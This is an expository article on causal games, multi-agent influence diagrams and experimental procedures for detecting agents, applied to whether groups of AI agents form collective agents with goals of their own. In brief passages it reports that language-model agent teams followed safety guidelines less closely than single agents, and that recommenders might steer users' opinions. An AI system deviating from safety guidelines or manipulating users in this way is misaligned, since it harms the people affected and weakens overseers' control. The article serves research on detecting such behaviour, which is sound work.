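# Causal games and multi-agent influence diagrams as a test for collective agency in groups of AI systems

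## The question and the causal models used to ask it

Causal games and multi-agent influence diagrams are graphical models of situations in which several decision-makers affect one another. AI safety researchers have begun to use them to ask whether a group of AI systems acting together is itself a decision-maker, in addition to its members. For example, three language-model agents might write, test and deploy a company's software. If one can also predict what the three do together by treating them as a single decision-maker with its own aim, there is a case for counting the group as a fourth decision-maker.

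People already say that a country wants a treaty or that a firm is trying a new strategy, and such descriptions help others predict what the country or firm will do. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) call a group a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. Many philosophers who write about shared intention require more, for example that the members form a picture of each other's minds. The behavioural account is easier to apply to software because it doesn't consider the members' inner workings.

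The question matters for safety because a group might pursue a goal that no member has, and testing members one at a time could miss it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also warns that combining several systems may remove limits on ability that make a single system safer, such as a narrow field of use or a lack of long-term memory. It calls discussion of such effects "necessarily quite speculative" because they are hard to identify in both theory and practice.

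The evidence is firmer for the weaker claim that a group can behave differently from its members. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared groups of language-model agents with the same model working alone, on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with safety guidelines. The groups, arranged as a consultancy and a software team, did better on the business goals but followed the guidelines less closely. This doesn't show that a group had a goal, since each member might have left the guidelines for another to check. Attributing a goal to a group requires a way to tell an aim from a side effect. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses information theory to look for group-level structure, whereas the causal approach involves working out what the group would do if its actions had different effects.

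### Causal graphs and influence diagrams

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. For example, the graph altitude → air temperature has two variables. An intervention is a change that someone makes to a variable from outside. If someone carries a thermometer up a mountain, the reading falls, but if someone warms the air with a heater, the altitude doesn't change. These interventions show that the arrow points from altitude to temperature, which the correlation between the two variables can't show on its own.

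Each variable in the model has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, the variables with an arrow into it. The product of these distributions gives the probability of any complete assignment of values to the variables. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causality, uses two kinds of intervention. A hard intervention sets a variable to one value and cuts every arrow into it. A soft intervention replaces the variable's distribution with another and may give it different parents. Under both kinds, every other variable keeps the same distribution given its parents.

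An influence diagram adds a decision-maker to such a graph. It uses circles for chance variables, squares for decisions, and diamonds for utilities, which measure how well things turn out for the decision-maker. The standard small example comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). A mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and can go left or right. The floor is icy, and there is cheese in one of the two end squares. The diagram is a single chain, choice (decision) → position (chance) → cheese (utility). The first arrow includes the effect of the ice, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The second arrow includes the cheese's location, which is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not.

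The diagram gives no probability distribution for the square decision node. The decision-maker supplies one by adopting a decision rule, a function from what it observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Arrows into a decision node therefore show what the decision-maker observes. The mouse's node has no incoming arrows, so the mouse's rule can only be to go right, to go left, or to choose between them at random.

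### Games with several agents

A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, is a graph of the same kind whose decisions and utilities belong to more than one agent, usually with each agent's nodes in a different colour. Koller and Milch (2003), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, recommend it because the usual ways of writing down a game hide much of its structure. A game tree has a separate branch for every possible course of play. In an earlier paper of the same title, Koller and Milch (2001) gave the example of landowners along a new road who choose in turn what to build, each seeing only the plots just to the north. The tree grows exponentially with the number of owners, while the MAID grows linearly.

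Hammond and colleagues illustrate their framework with a two-player job market game. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm then uses an automated hiring system to decide whether to offer the worker a job. The system receives the worker's education as input, but not their temperament. In the MAID, temperament is a circle with an arrow to the worker's decision, which has an arrow to the firm's decision. There is no arrow from temperament to the firm's decision because the hiring system has no access to it. The worker's utility depends on all three variables, and the firm's depends on temperament and the offer. A job adds 5 to the worker's utility, while university lowers it by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from turning a hard worker away.

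| Worker | University | Payoffs with an offer (worker, firm) | Payoffs with a rejection (worker, firm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | Yes | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working | No | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy | Yes | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy | No | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

The worker's decision rule gives a probability of going to university for each temperament. The firm's gives a probability of an offer to graduates and another to everyone else. Once both rules are in place no decision remains open, and the probability of any course of events is a plain product:

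P(temperament) × P(university | temperament) × P(offer | university)

From this, one can compute each agent's expected payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a set of decision rules for all the agents in which no agent could raise its expected payoff by changing only its own rules.

If half of all workers are hard-working, the game has three sorts of equilibrium.

- Nobody goes to university and the firm hires people without degrees. An offer is then worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 to the firm, against −0.5 for a rejection. The worker gets 5. How the firm would treat graduates makes no difference, as there are none.
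- Lazy workers stay away and hard workers go half the time. The firm hires every graduate and four in five of the rest. A hard worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 by studying and 0.8 × 5 = 4 by not studying, so has no reason to prefer either. The worker's expected payoff is 4.
- Everyone goes. The firm hires graduates, and would hire a non-graduate with probability at most 3/5. The worker expects 3.5, having paid for a degree that tells the firm nothing.

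The payoffs alone don't determine what will happen, so a question about the game generally has one answer for each equilibrium.

A causal game is a MAID whose arrows are causal under whatever decision rules the agents adopt. MAIDs in general don't have to meet this condition, which lets one ask about interventions as well as observations. In the second equilibrium, observing that a worker went to university and forcing a worker to go lead to different expected payoffs. Someone who learns that a worker went to university can infer that the worker is hard-working, and should expect the worker to receive 4. If someone instead forces a worker to enrol, and the firm doesn't know, the worker may equally well be lazy and the expected payoff drops to 3.5. In the first equilibrium, forced enrolment can hurt the worker. The firm set its rule for graduates when there were no graduates, and the worker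 expects 3.5 if that rule is to hire them but −1.5 if it is to reject them.

Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament, and the firm learns this before setting its hiring rule. The firm can no longer infer temperament from a degree, its best choice is to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25. Conditioning on the original game's equilibria can't give this answer, because the worker doesn't choose at random in this way in any of them.

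Forced enrolment is an object-level intervention, made after the agents have chosen their decision rules, so they cannot adapt those rules to it. The lottery is a mechanism intervention, which agents can learn about and adapt to before they choose their rules. Hammond and colleagues call these "post-policy" and "pre-policy" interventions, and stress that the difference is what the agents know when they choose their rules, regardless of the order of moves in the game.

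### Mechanism variables

An ordinary causal graph can't represent a mechanism intervention, because it doesn't show how decision rules respond to anything. Hammond and colleagues therefore add a mechanism variable for each of the game's original variables, the object variables (actions, states, payoffs). Each mechanism variable fixes how an object variable depends on its direct causes. For a decision, the mechanism variable is the decision rule. The mouse's chain of three object variables gains three mechanism variables, which *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) labels the policy, the iciness and the cheese distribution.

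The result is a mechanised graph, and the new part is the arrows among the mechanism variables. One arrow runs from iciness to the mouse's decision rule, and another runs from the cheese distribution to that rule. These arrows run against the direction of the original object-level chain, in which the choice affects the position and the position affects the cheese, because how the mouse chooses depends on where its choices lead. The mouse only has to learn about the ice and the cheese beforehand, for example over many repeated trials, so no object variable has to influence its own past.

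Koller and Milch had studied a narrower version of these arrows, which they called strategic relevance. A second decision is strategically relevant to a first if finding the best rule for the first requires knowing the rule for the second. In their example, Alice considers poisoning a tree in her neighbour Bob's yard because it blocks the ocean view from her patio. Bob cannot tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is sick and may call a tree doctor. Alice's best choice depends on Bob's rule for calling the doctor, but Bob's best choice doesn't depend on Alice's rule, because once he sees the state of the tree, the cause of any sickness doesn't affect whether it will survive.

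In the job market, whether a degree is worth having depends on whom the firm hires, and whom the firm should hire depends on who gets degrees. The mechanised graph therefore contains a loop between the two decision rules, though there is no loop among the object variables. The share of hard workers also has an arrow to each rule. The firm's payoffs have an arrow to the firm's rule but not to the worker's, because once the firm's rule is given, the worker's best choice doesn't depend on the firm's payoffs.

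A loop can have many consistent settings, or none, so the model must also specify how agents choose. Hammond and colleagues give each decision a rationality relation, which lists the decision rules the agent might adopt for each setting of all the other mechanism variables. The most common choice allows only best responses, meaning rules that maximise the agent's expected utility given that setting. It lists several rules when they are equally good, as when the firm is indifferent about graduates who never turn up. Other relations can describe an agent that accepts a nearly optimal rule. A solution is a setting of all the mechanism variables in which each is consistent with the rest. If every agent has one decision and plays best responses, the solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria.

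### What makes a system an agent

In all of these diagrams, the modeller decides who the agents are by drawing squares for their decisions. Kenton and colleagues wanted a basis for that choice, so they define an agent, in short, as a system that would adopt a different decision rule if its actions affected the world differently.

If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by landing on the right with the cheese there or by slipping to the left with the cheese there, so it succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Going left succeeds with probability 0.30, so the best rule is to go right. If the cheese is instead on the right with probability 0.1, and the mouse learns this, going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, and the rule should change to going left. Changing the ice has the same effect. If the mouse lands on its chosen side only a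 quarter of the time and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, going right again succeeds with probability 0.30. If both changes happen together, they cancel out and going right is best. A mouse whose rule follows these changes goes right *because* of where the cheese is.

On this definition, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, even though it reduces the flow of water perfectly, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would pick another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

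The rock is also one reason Kenton and colleagues didn't define agency by what a system actually does. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had proposed in 2018 that a system is an agent to the extent that naming an objective shortens the description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this measure can count the rock as an agent, because its behaviour happens to fit an objective. They add that the measure doesn't work when a system makes a single two-way choice, because the description of that choice is already as short as it can be. The mouse makes such a choice and still passes the causal test. However, watching a system is generally not enough to apply the causal definition. One has to change the world, or have good grounds for saying what would happen if one did.

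Whether a borderline system counts as an agent depends on how much of its history one includes. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished system generally does not once its parameters are frozen. Language models fit this division less neatly. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, which studies AI agents with causal models, note that one can teach a language model some things in its prompt. A model might therefore adapt to some changes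 without retraining.

Jørgensen and colleagues restate the definition so that it fits any rationality relation. In their version, a decision rule belongs to an agent, relative to a rationality relation and a utility function, if the relation allows that rule for that utility function in every context. They also drop the utility nodes and treat utility as a function of the other variables, because two agents may care about the same thing in opposite ways. If one wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and the other wants as few as possible, their utility nodes would be linked by logic, but the arrows in a causal graph are supposed to represent causes.

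As they point out, this version has a loophole. If anything is assigned a constant utility function, so that every outcome is equally good, whatever it does is a best response. The rock then qualifies as an agent with no preferences, which is not false but is uninformative, because the description fits every possible behaviour. They therefore single out non-trivial agents, whose behaviour, given what they observe, differs between at least two contexts. The mouse meets this condition, unlike the rock. The same loophole applies to groups, so the claim that a group of AI systems is a collective agent has little content unless the group is a non-trivial agent.

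### How the framework developed

Howard and Matheson's influence diagrams, published in 1984, had a single decision-maker. Koller and Milch extended them to several in 2001, mainly to find equilibria with less computation, and published their journal article on multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) in 2003. In 2022, Kenton and colleagues supplied the causal definition of an agent and algorithms for finding agents by experiment. Their mechanism variables came from a paper by Hammond and colleagues that was published in full the next year. In all of these works the agents are individuals. Koller and Milch, like Hammond and colleagues, start from a given list of agents, while Kenton and colleagues work out which nodes of a graph are decisions and which agent each belongs to. MacDermott and colleagues listed football teams and governments as examples of agents, but left open the question of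 when agency emerges from parts that have less of it. Jørgensen and colleagues, including Hammond, gave the first formal treatment of groups within this line of work in 2026. They compare a detailed model with a simpler one that replaces the group with a single decision node, and ask whether the two agree under intervention. They call this relation mechanised abstraction.

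## Choosing the variables, the interventions and the time scale

To test whether a system is an agent in the causal sense, one has to choose which variables to put in the graph, which interventions to make, and how long to wait for a response. Any of these choices can change whether the system counts as an agent, or which system is being tested.

### Which variables to include

Kenton and colleagues recommend that each variable stand for something that matters to the question, either as a means by which a possible agent could exert influence or as something it might value. It must be clear how to measure both the variable and its mechanism variable, and how to set them from outside. The variable's possible values should cover every case without overlapping. The variables should also be logically independent, meaning that no value of one rules out a value of another.

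In the software team of three language-model agents, whether a release passes its tests is a suitable variable, because an experimenter can look it up and can also force a pass or a failure. The team's "commitment to quality" is unsuitable, because it has no clear meaning to set it. A deployment decision with only the values "release" and "hold back" is incomplete if the deploying agent can also ask a human. If the graph has a variable for the number of bugs each member fixes, it can't also have one for the total, because nobody can change the total while holding the members' numbers fixed.

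Logical independence also rules out adding a node for the group's joint action beside the nodes for the members' actions and testing whether the new node is a decision. The members' actions already fix the joint action, so there is no way to intervene on it separately. This is a good reason to put the members and the group in separate models, as Jørgensen and colleagues do.

The variables' level of detail also matters. Suppose the only record of the software team's behaviour is whether it released software each week. If the team responds to a change in the market by testing different features but releases just as often, it will appear not to have responded. Kenton and colleagues warn that the coarseness of the variables may affect whether one finds an agent, and leave a general treatment to future work.

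### How a missing variable changes the labels

Even when every variable meets these conditions, the labels "decision" and "utility" depend on which other variables are in the graph. Roughly, Kenton and colleagues label a variable a decision if its mechanism adapts to what happens downstream, and a utility if the decision-maker responds to changes in it for its own sake.

Their example of a mouse on an icy floor shows what can go wrong. When the graph includes the full chain from choice to position to cheese, the choice is the decision and getting the cheese is the utility.

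A smaller graph might leave out the cheese. If someone changes the ice so that it sends the mouse the wrong way three times in four, the mouse starts choosing left in order to end up on the right. No variable in this graph is downstream of the mouse's position, so position gets the label "utility", and the mouse appears to like being on the right. This description predicts the mouse's behaviour well until someone moves the cheese, and then the mouse seems to change its preference for no reason.

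If one leaves out the choice instead, the graph is just position → cheese. The mouse chooses right but slips a quarter of the time, so it ends up on the right 75% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this, the mouse ends up on the right only 25% of the time. The mouse's position now changes with where the cheese usually is, so position gets the label "decision", although the mouse doesn't fully control where it ends up.

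Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to show that the choice of variables affects which one is identified as a decision and what its goal is. A designer's blueprint affects the thermometer that a factory builds, which affects whether the reading is correct. A modeller who includes all three variables identifies the blueprint as a decision, with correct readings as its goal. If the modeller omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller instead omits the correctness of the reading, the blueprint is still a decision, but its goal is a certain kind of thermometer. They argue that these descriptions are all reasonable and don't contradict each other. When the blueprint is in the graph, the thermometer's mechanism variable describes how the factory turns a blueprint into a thermometer. Without the blueprint, the same symbol describes which thermometers get made,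 and so includes the designer's choices.

For a group of AI systems, omitting a utility is probably the more serious mistake. If the graph for the software team stops at the number of releases, then releases may look like the team's goal, even if the team only responds to them because they bring in revenue. To find out whether the goal is releases or revenue, an experimenter would have to break the link between the two, let the team learn of it, and see whether the team still adapts to changes in how releases come about. This test requires revenue to be in the graph. No procedure can guarantee that the list of variables is complete, so any claim about what a group wants should include that list.

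### What to change, and who knows about it

The same physical change can be a mechanism intervention or an object-level one, depending on whether it lasts. Suppose the mouse plays many rounds and learns only from earlier ones. If someone puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9 in every round, the mouse learns to go left and still gets the cheese with probability 0.70. If someone makes the same change in a single round, after the mouse has finished learning, it goes right as usual and gets the cheese with probability 0.30. The lasting change is a mechanism intervention, and the single-round change is an object-level one. Only the lasting change tests whether the mouse is an agent, because no agent could adapt to a change it had no way to learn about.

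This set-up also gives mechanism variables a concrete meaning. One measures the mouse's decision rule by watching many rounds after learning has settled. Kenton and colleagues admit that this would strictly require infinitely many rounds.

With several agents, some may know about a change while others don't. Hammond and colleagues considered changes that either every agent or no agent could adapt to. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to changes that only some agents can adapt to. One of its examples is a game with the following payoffs, with the leader's payoff first in each cell and the follower's second.

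| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, and left is the follower's best reply to it, so the only Nash equilibrium gives the leader 2. Fixing the leader's decision rule at "bottom" raises the leader's payoff to 3 if the follower learns of the change before choosing a rule, because the follower then switches to right. Otherwise the follower keeps playing left and the leader's payoff falls to 1. (The paper's discussion puts this last payoff at 2, but the payoffs in its appendix give 1.)

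A reward can also make the outcome worse when only some of the agents know about it. In Mishra and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each get one year in jail if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other gets five years. Both therefore defect, for a total of four years. Suppose someone tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will now go free if both cooperate. Bob still defects, but Alice now sees two equilibria, both cooperating and both defecting. If she is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the expected total is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 years, half a year more than without the offer.

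Something similar could easily happen in a test of an AI group if an experimenter changes the payoffs but updates only one member's prompt. The members may then work at cross purposes. That would be weak evidence against a shared aim, since a well-coordinated team of people would also struggle to coordinate if only one of them knew about the change.

Mishra and colleagues also ask which kinds of intervention one needs. They list four:

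- replacing the way an object variable depends on its direct causes, which includes fixing it at one value
- replacing a mechanism variable, or the rationality relation that governs it
- adding an object variable
- removing an object variable.

They prove that this list is sound and complete. Soundness means that everything on the list is a causal intervention, and completeness means that some combination of the four reproduces any causal intervention. The list is complete because one game can be turned into any other by adding all the new game's variables, removing all the old game's variables, and attaching the rationality relations that the new game requires. Replacing an object variable's dependence is on the list only for convenience, because removing the variable and adding a new version has the same effect.

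A second theorem applies to any set of changes, whichever agents can see each one. There is always an ordered series of steps in which each agent can choose its rule at a stage when the game exactly matches that agent's beliefs about it. The proof constructs the series by making the changes that one agent can see, then undoing them and making those that the next agent can see.

These theorems show that the four kinds of intervention suffice to *describe* any experiment on a causal game. They don't establish which experiments would suffice to detect an agent, or whether anyone could carry them out on a real system. Mishra and colleagues note that computing the outcome is intractable in general, and they use only small teaching examples.

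One of their results is that an intervention on an object variable can remove an agent's reason to respond to another agent. In the job market game, if someone forces every worker to go to university and the firm knows this, the firm's best rule no longer depends on how workers would have chosen, and the loop between the two decision rules disappears. Hiding degrees from the firm also removes the dependence. An experimenter who cuts the messages between two AI agents to see what each does alone may therefore be studying a group with different incentives from the original. Mishra and colleagues call a change "incentive invariant" if it leaves the pattern of dependence among the mechanism variables unchanged.

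### How long to wait, and what counts as the system

A thermostat adapts only if the time scale is long enough to include its design, and a trained policy with frozen weights generally adapts only if the time scale includes retraining. The short and long time scales give opposite results because the short one covers only the thermostat or policy, while the long one also covers the process that made it. Kenton and colleagues think this process is often part of the relevant system for detecting goal-directed behaviour, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

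Their example of a content recommender shows why this matters for safety. Recommenders might nudge people towards extreme views, because people with such views click more predictably. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks. Their diagram had no path from the recommendation through the user's changed opinions to the reward, so they concluded that the recommender had no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether it has this incentive depends on how the user model is made. If developers fit the model to past clicks, as is common, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, and the recommender trained on it will change its policy too. By their criterion, the recommender is then influencing people in a goal-directed way. A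 diagram of a single recommendation does not show this, because the adaptation happens when developers refit the model and retrain the recommender.

A group of language-model agents could adapt through several channels, and each adds something different to the system being judged.

| Channel | What changes when the group adapts | What becomes part of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The members' weights | The training algorithm and whatever supplies the rewards |
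| Prompts | The text that members read before acting | The author of the prompts, if the author works out the new behaviour |
| Shared memory | Notes that members leave for later runs | The memory store and the series of runs that fills it |
| Routing of tasks | Which member gets which task | The router and its records of past performance |
| Human redesign | Any of these, or the list of members | The engineers, and the aims of their employer |

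Suppose the cost of a failed release to the software company rises tenfold. If engineers respond by rewriting the prompts to demand more tests, the team's behaviour changes as an agent's would, but it was the engineers who adapted, as the designers did with the thermostat. If the new prompt only states the new cost, and the members work out for themselves that they should test more, the case that the members adapted is much stronger. An experimenter who wants to judge the members alone should therefore include facts in the prompt but not advice.

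Routing needs similar care. A simple routing program might send risky tasks to whichever member has had the fewest failures. After the cost rises, it could apply this rule more strictly, making releases safer even though no member had changed its decision rule. A test of the whole system would then find adaptation that separate tests of each member would not. This wouldn't show that the group is a collective agent, since the router might be the only part that adapts.

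The length of the test matters when agents have memory. A team that writes down what went wrong after each release may need dozens of releases before its behaviour changes, and a test that starts every run with an empty memory store would miss that change. Jørgensen and colleagues mention that language-model agents can also coordinate indirectly through a shared environment. In the software team, comments in the code could serve the same purpose as a memory store, and wiping the store wouldn't remove them.

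Waiting longer isn't always better. Over years, people can redesign almost any product, so nearly any product whose makers respond to their customers will pass the test. Learning that never settles is also a problem. The models in Jørgensen and colleagues' paper describe only solutions, not how agents reach them, and as they point out, agents that learn at the same time can go round in cycles. The decision rule an experimenter measures then depends on when they measure it, and a difference between measurements taken before and after an intervention may have nothing to do with the intervention.

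### Whether the verdict is only relative

One could object that the distinction between object and mechanism variables is arbitrary, and an example from Kenton and colleagues' appendix lends this some support. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options and gets a reward each time. If a modeller draws two rounds in full, the decision rule in the second round depends on the option and reward in the first, which are ordinary object variables. If the modeller instead leaves out the first round's option and reward and merges the mechanism variables of the two rounds, the influence that ran through the first reward becomes a direct arrow from the reward's mechanism to the decision rule. An arrow between mechanism variables can therefore summarise past events that another modeller would have drawn as object variables.

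No fact about the world settles which variables are mechanisms and which are object variables, but defining a single round leaves the modeller much less freedom. Whatever stays fixed during a round is a mechanism, and whatever takes a value within it is an object variable. Kenton and colleagues describe a case where mixing the two caused confusion. Langlois and Everitt had studied learning agents whose actions a human can override, and had drawn the agent's policy as an ordinary decision within the round, with an arrow into it from the override. A reader could take this to mean that the agent sees whether a human will override it before it acts. In fact, the agent sees only the current state, and it adapts to overrides because they were part of its training.

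A broader challenge comes from Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that one can attribute agency to a system only relative to a frame, by which they mean four commitments:

- a boundary between the system and its surroundings
- a way of telling whether the system is the source of its own actions, such as a set of causal variables
- a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones
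- a choice of which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

On the boundary, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person explores a room with a stick, one could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the room. The same question arises for a group's memory store. On the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues, who say themselves that their results hold relative to a choice of variables. On goals, they note that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° fits the goal of setting it to 20°. On adaptation, they observe that a fixed policy can respond differently to different inputs, and yet always responds in the same way to the same input. Whether this is adaptive depends on what one compares. (For the same reason, a group with frozen rules can look adaptive if the modeller leaves out an input that its members can see.)

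Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar position, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

If verdicts about agency are relative to a frame, the point of testing depends on whether they are also arbitrary. Abel and colleagues call the commitments behind a frame arbitrary, but they describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave both a formal definition of a frame and a way of choosing one to later work. A car's speed is also relative to a frame, but it isn't a matter of opinion, because a speedometer can be wrong once the road has been chosen as the frame.

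The causal test works the same way. Once we fix the variables, the interventions, who knows about them and the time scale, the claim that the mouse is an agent implies predictions that can fail. After someone moves the cheese and the mouse has had time to learn, it should go left. If it keeps going right, the claim is false under those choices, and anyone who repeats the experiment with the same choices should get the same result. The broken thermostat also fails the test, because it doesn't change its output when the effects of that output change. Abel and colleagues could answer that requiring this kind of change is itself a commitment about which goals are meaningful. That's correct, but some systems don't meet the requirement, so the test result is still informative.

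Verdicts in different frames must also be consistent with one another. For example, the full model of the mouse implies that someone who records only its position will see it on the right 75% of the time before the cheese moves and 25% of the time afterwards. If that person sees something else, at least one of the two models is wrong.

The purpose of a test often settles the choice of frame. A company that wants to know whether its deployed agents could pursue a new aim without help should leave the engineers and retraining out of the system. A regulator asking whether the company's recommender steers people's opinions should include them, because the steering may happen through retraining. It helps to fix the frame before seeing any results, because testers could otherwise redraw the boundary until they got the result they wanted.

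An experimenter can also vary the frame to find out where the adaptation takes place. Suppose the software team responds to the higher penalty for failure when it has its shared memory, but stops responding when someone disables only the memory. The memory is then necessary for the team's adaptation, wherever one draws the team's boundary.

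## Finding the individual decision-makers by experiment

Once the variables, interventions and time scale are settled, an experimenter can look for the individual decision-makers. A program that follows a fixed script isn't a decision-maker, however many messages it sends, so knowing which programs make up an AI group isn't enough. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for turning experimental results into a diagram of the game. The experimenter draws the mechanised graph, then uses it to work out which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and which agent each belongs to.

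### Drawing the mechanised graph

The experimenter tests every ordered pair of variables, including the mechanism variables, for an arrow from the first to the second. To do this, the experimenter fixes all the other variables by intervention, changes the first, and checks whether the probability distribution of the second changes. If it changes for at least one setting of the other variables, the experimenter draws the arrow. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out causal discovery.

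Fixing the other variables separates direct effects from indirect ones. In the example of the mouse on the icy floor, the mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese, but only through its position. If someone holds the mouse on the right-hand square, its choice no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so there is no arrow from choice to cheese.

The mouse's model has three object variables and three mechanism variables. Of the 30 ordered pairs of variables, seven have arrows. Two arrows form the chain from choice to position to cheese, and three connect the mechanism variables to their respective object variables. The last two run into the mouse's decision rule, one from the ice and one from the cheese distribution.

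To see why the rule responds to both, let *p* be the probability that the mouse lands on the side it chose, and *q* the probability that the cheese is on the right. Going right succeeds with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). This is more than 1/2 exactly when *p* and *q* are both above 1/2 or both below it, so moving either one across 1/2 reverses the best rule.

Smaller changes have no effect. If *p* falls from 0.75 to 0.6 while *q* stays at 0.9, going right still succeeds with probability 0.58, so the mouse keeps going right. An experimenter who tried only this change would miss the arrow from the ice. For the same reason, an AI system's lack of response to a change is weak evidence against an arrow unless the change was large enough to make a different rule better.

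Before going on, the experimenter must check that each object variable in the finished graph has exactly one mechanism variable pointing to it, and that no object variable points to a mechanism variable. A graph that fails this check isn't a mechanised graph, probably because the experimenter divided the variables wrongly. For example, an arrow from a reward to a decision rule would suggest that the agent is learning within what the experimenter took to be a single round.

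### Telling decisions and utilities apart

An arrow between two mechanism variables doesn't prove that anyone is making a decision. The content recommender's developers refit the formula that predicts clicks whenever users start to behave differently, so the formula changes with users' behavior, but not in order to achieve anything. The arrows also don't show what a decision-maker values for its own sake. The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese.

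Kenton and colleagues therefore run two further tests on each arrow between mechanism variables. In the first, they cut the cause off from its effects, so that nothing downstream depends on it. If the other variable still responds to the cause, the cause matters for its own sake. In the second, they cut the responding variable off from its own effects. If it stops responding, it was responding because of what it could bring about. They call an arrow "terminal" if both results occur.

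| Arrow into the mouse's rule | Cause cut off from its effects | Mouse's choice cut off from its effects | Terminal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the ice | Response vanishes | Response vanishes | No |
| From the cheese distribution | Response survives | Response vanishes | Yes |

Someone could cut the mouse's position off from its effects by handing out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to care where it lands, so it stops responding to the ice. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still responds to the cheese distribution. Someone could cut off the mouse's choice by carrying it to a random square whatever it chooses. Its choice then makes no difference, so moving the cheese no longer changes its decision rule.

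The mouse has to know about these cuts, so they must be mechanism interventions that last for many rounds.

The recommender's click formula fails the test. The predicted clicks have no further effects in the diagram, so there is nothing to cut. The formula keeps responding to users, so the arrow into it is not terminal.

The terminal arrows determine the rest of the diagram. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism variable, and a utility if a terminal arrow runs out of its mechanism variable. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a path of terminal arrows connects them, regardless of the arrows' direction. The mouse's graph has one terminal arrow, so there is one agent, whose decision is which way to go and whose utility is getting the cheese. The job market has two terminal arrows, one from the worker's payoffs to the worker's rule and one from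 the firm's payoffs to the firm's rule. No terminal arrow connects the two pairs, so there are two agents.

If a system has no agents, its mechanism variables have no arrows between them. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a chain of three variables. A physical case would be altitude → air temperature → whether a puddle is frozen. If the air began to cool faster with height, water would still freeze at the same temperature. For a system like this, the procedure finds no decisions or utilities and returns an ordinary causal graph.

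Much of causal machine learning assumes that all mechanisms are independent in this way. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when agents help produce the data, as in much of sociology or in data recorded while a reinforcement learner is training.

### What the guarantee requires

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure returns the correct diagram under five assumptions. In plain words, these are:

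1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected cluster, separate from every other agent's. Two of them are connected if the decision influences the utility by a route that doesn't pass through another of the agent's utilities.
2. Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent adopts the best rule for the new situation. The rule must be best in every circumstance the agent could face, including those that never arise in practice.
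3. An agent that finds several rules equally good always chooses between them in the same way.
4. Only decisions have terminal arrows running into their mechanism variables.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way, or set it to any constant if it has no causes.

Under these assumptions, the diagram has the right arrows, labels each variable correctly as a decision, utility or chance variable, and assigns the decisions and utilities to the right agents.

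The proof shows why the fifth assumption is needed. To detect a decision, the experimenter changes the environment so that the decision's value is copied step by step to one of the agent's utilities, which is 1 if the agent picks one option and 0 if it picks the other. The experimenter then reverses the last step, and the agent switches to the other option. In the mouse example, the experimenter removes the ice and always puts the cheese on the right, then always puts it on the left. Such changes are easy to make in a simulation, but nobody can make a real company's revenue depend on its software releases in any way they like.

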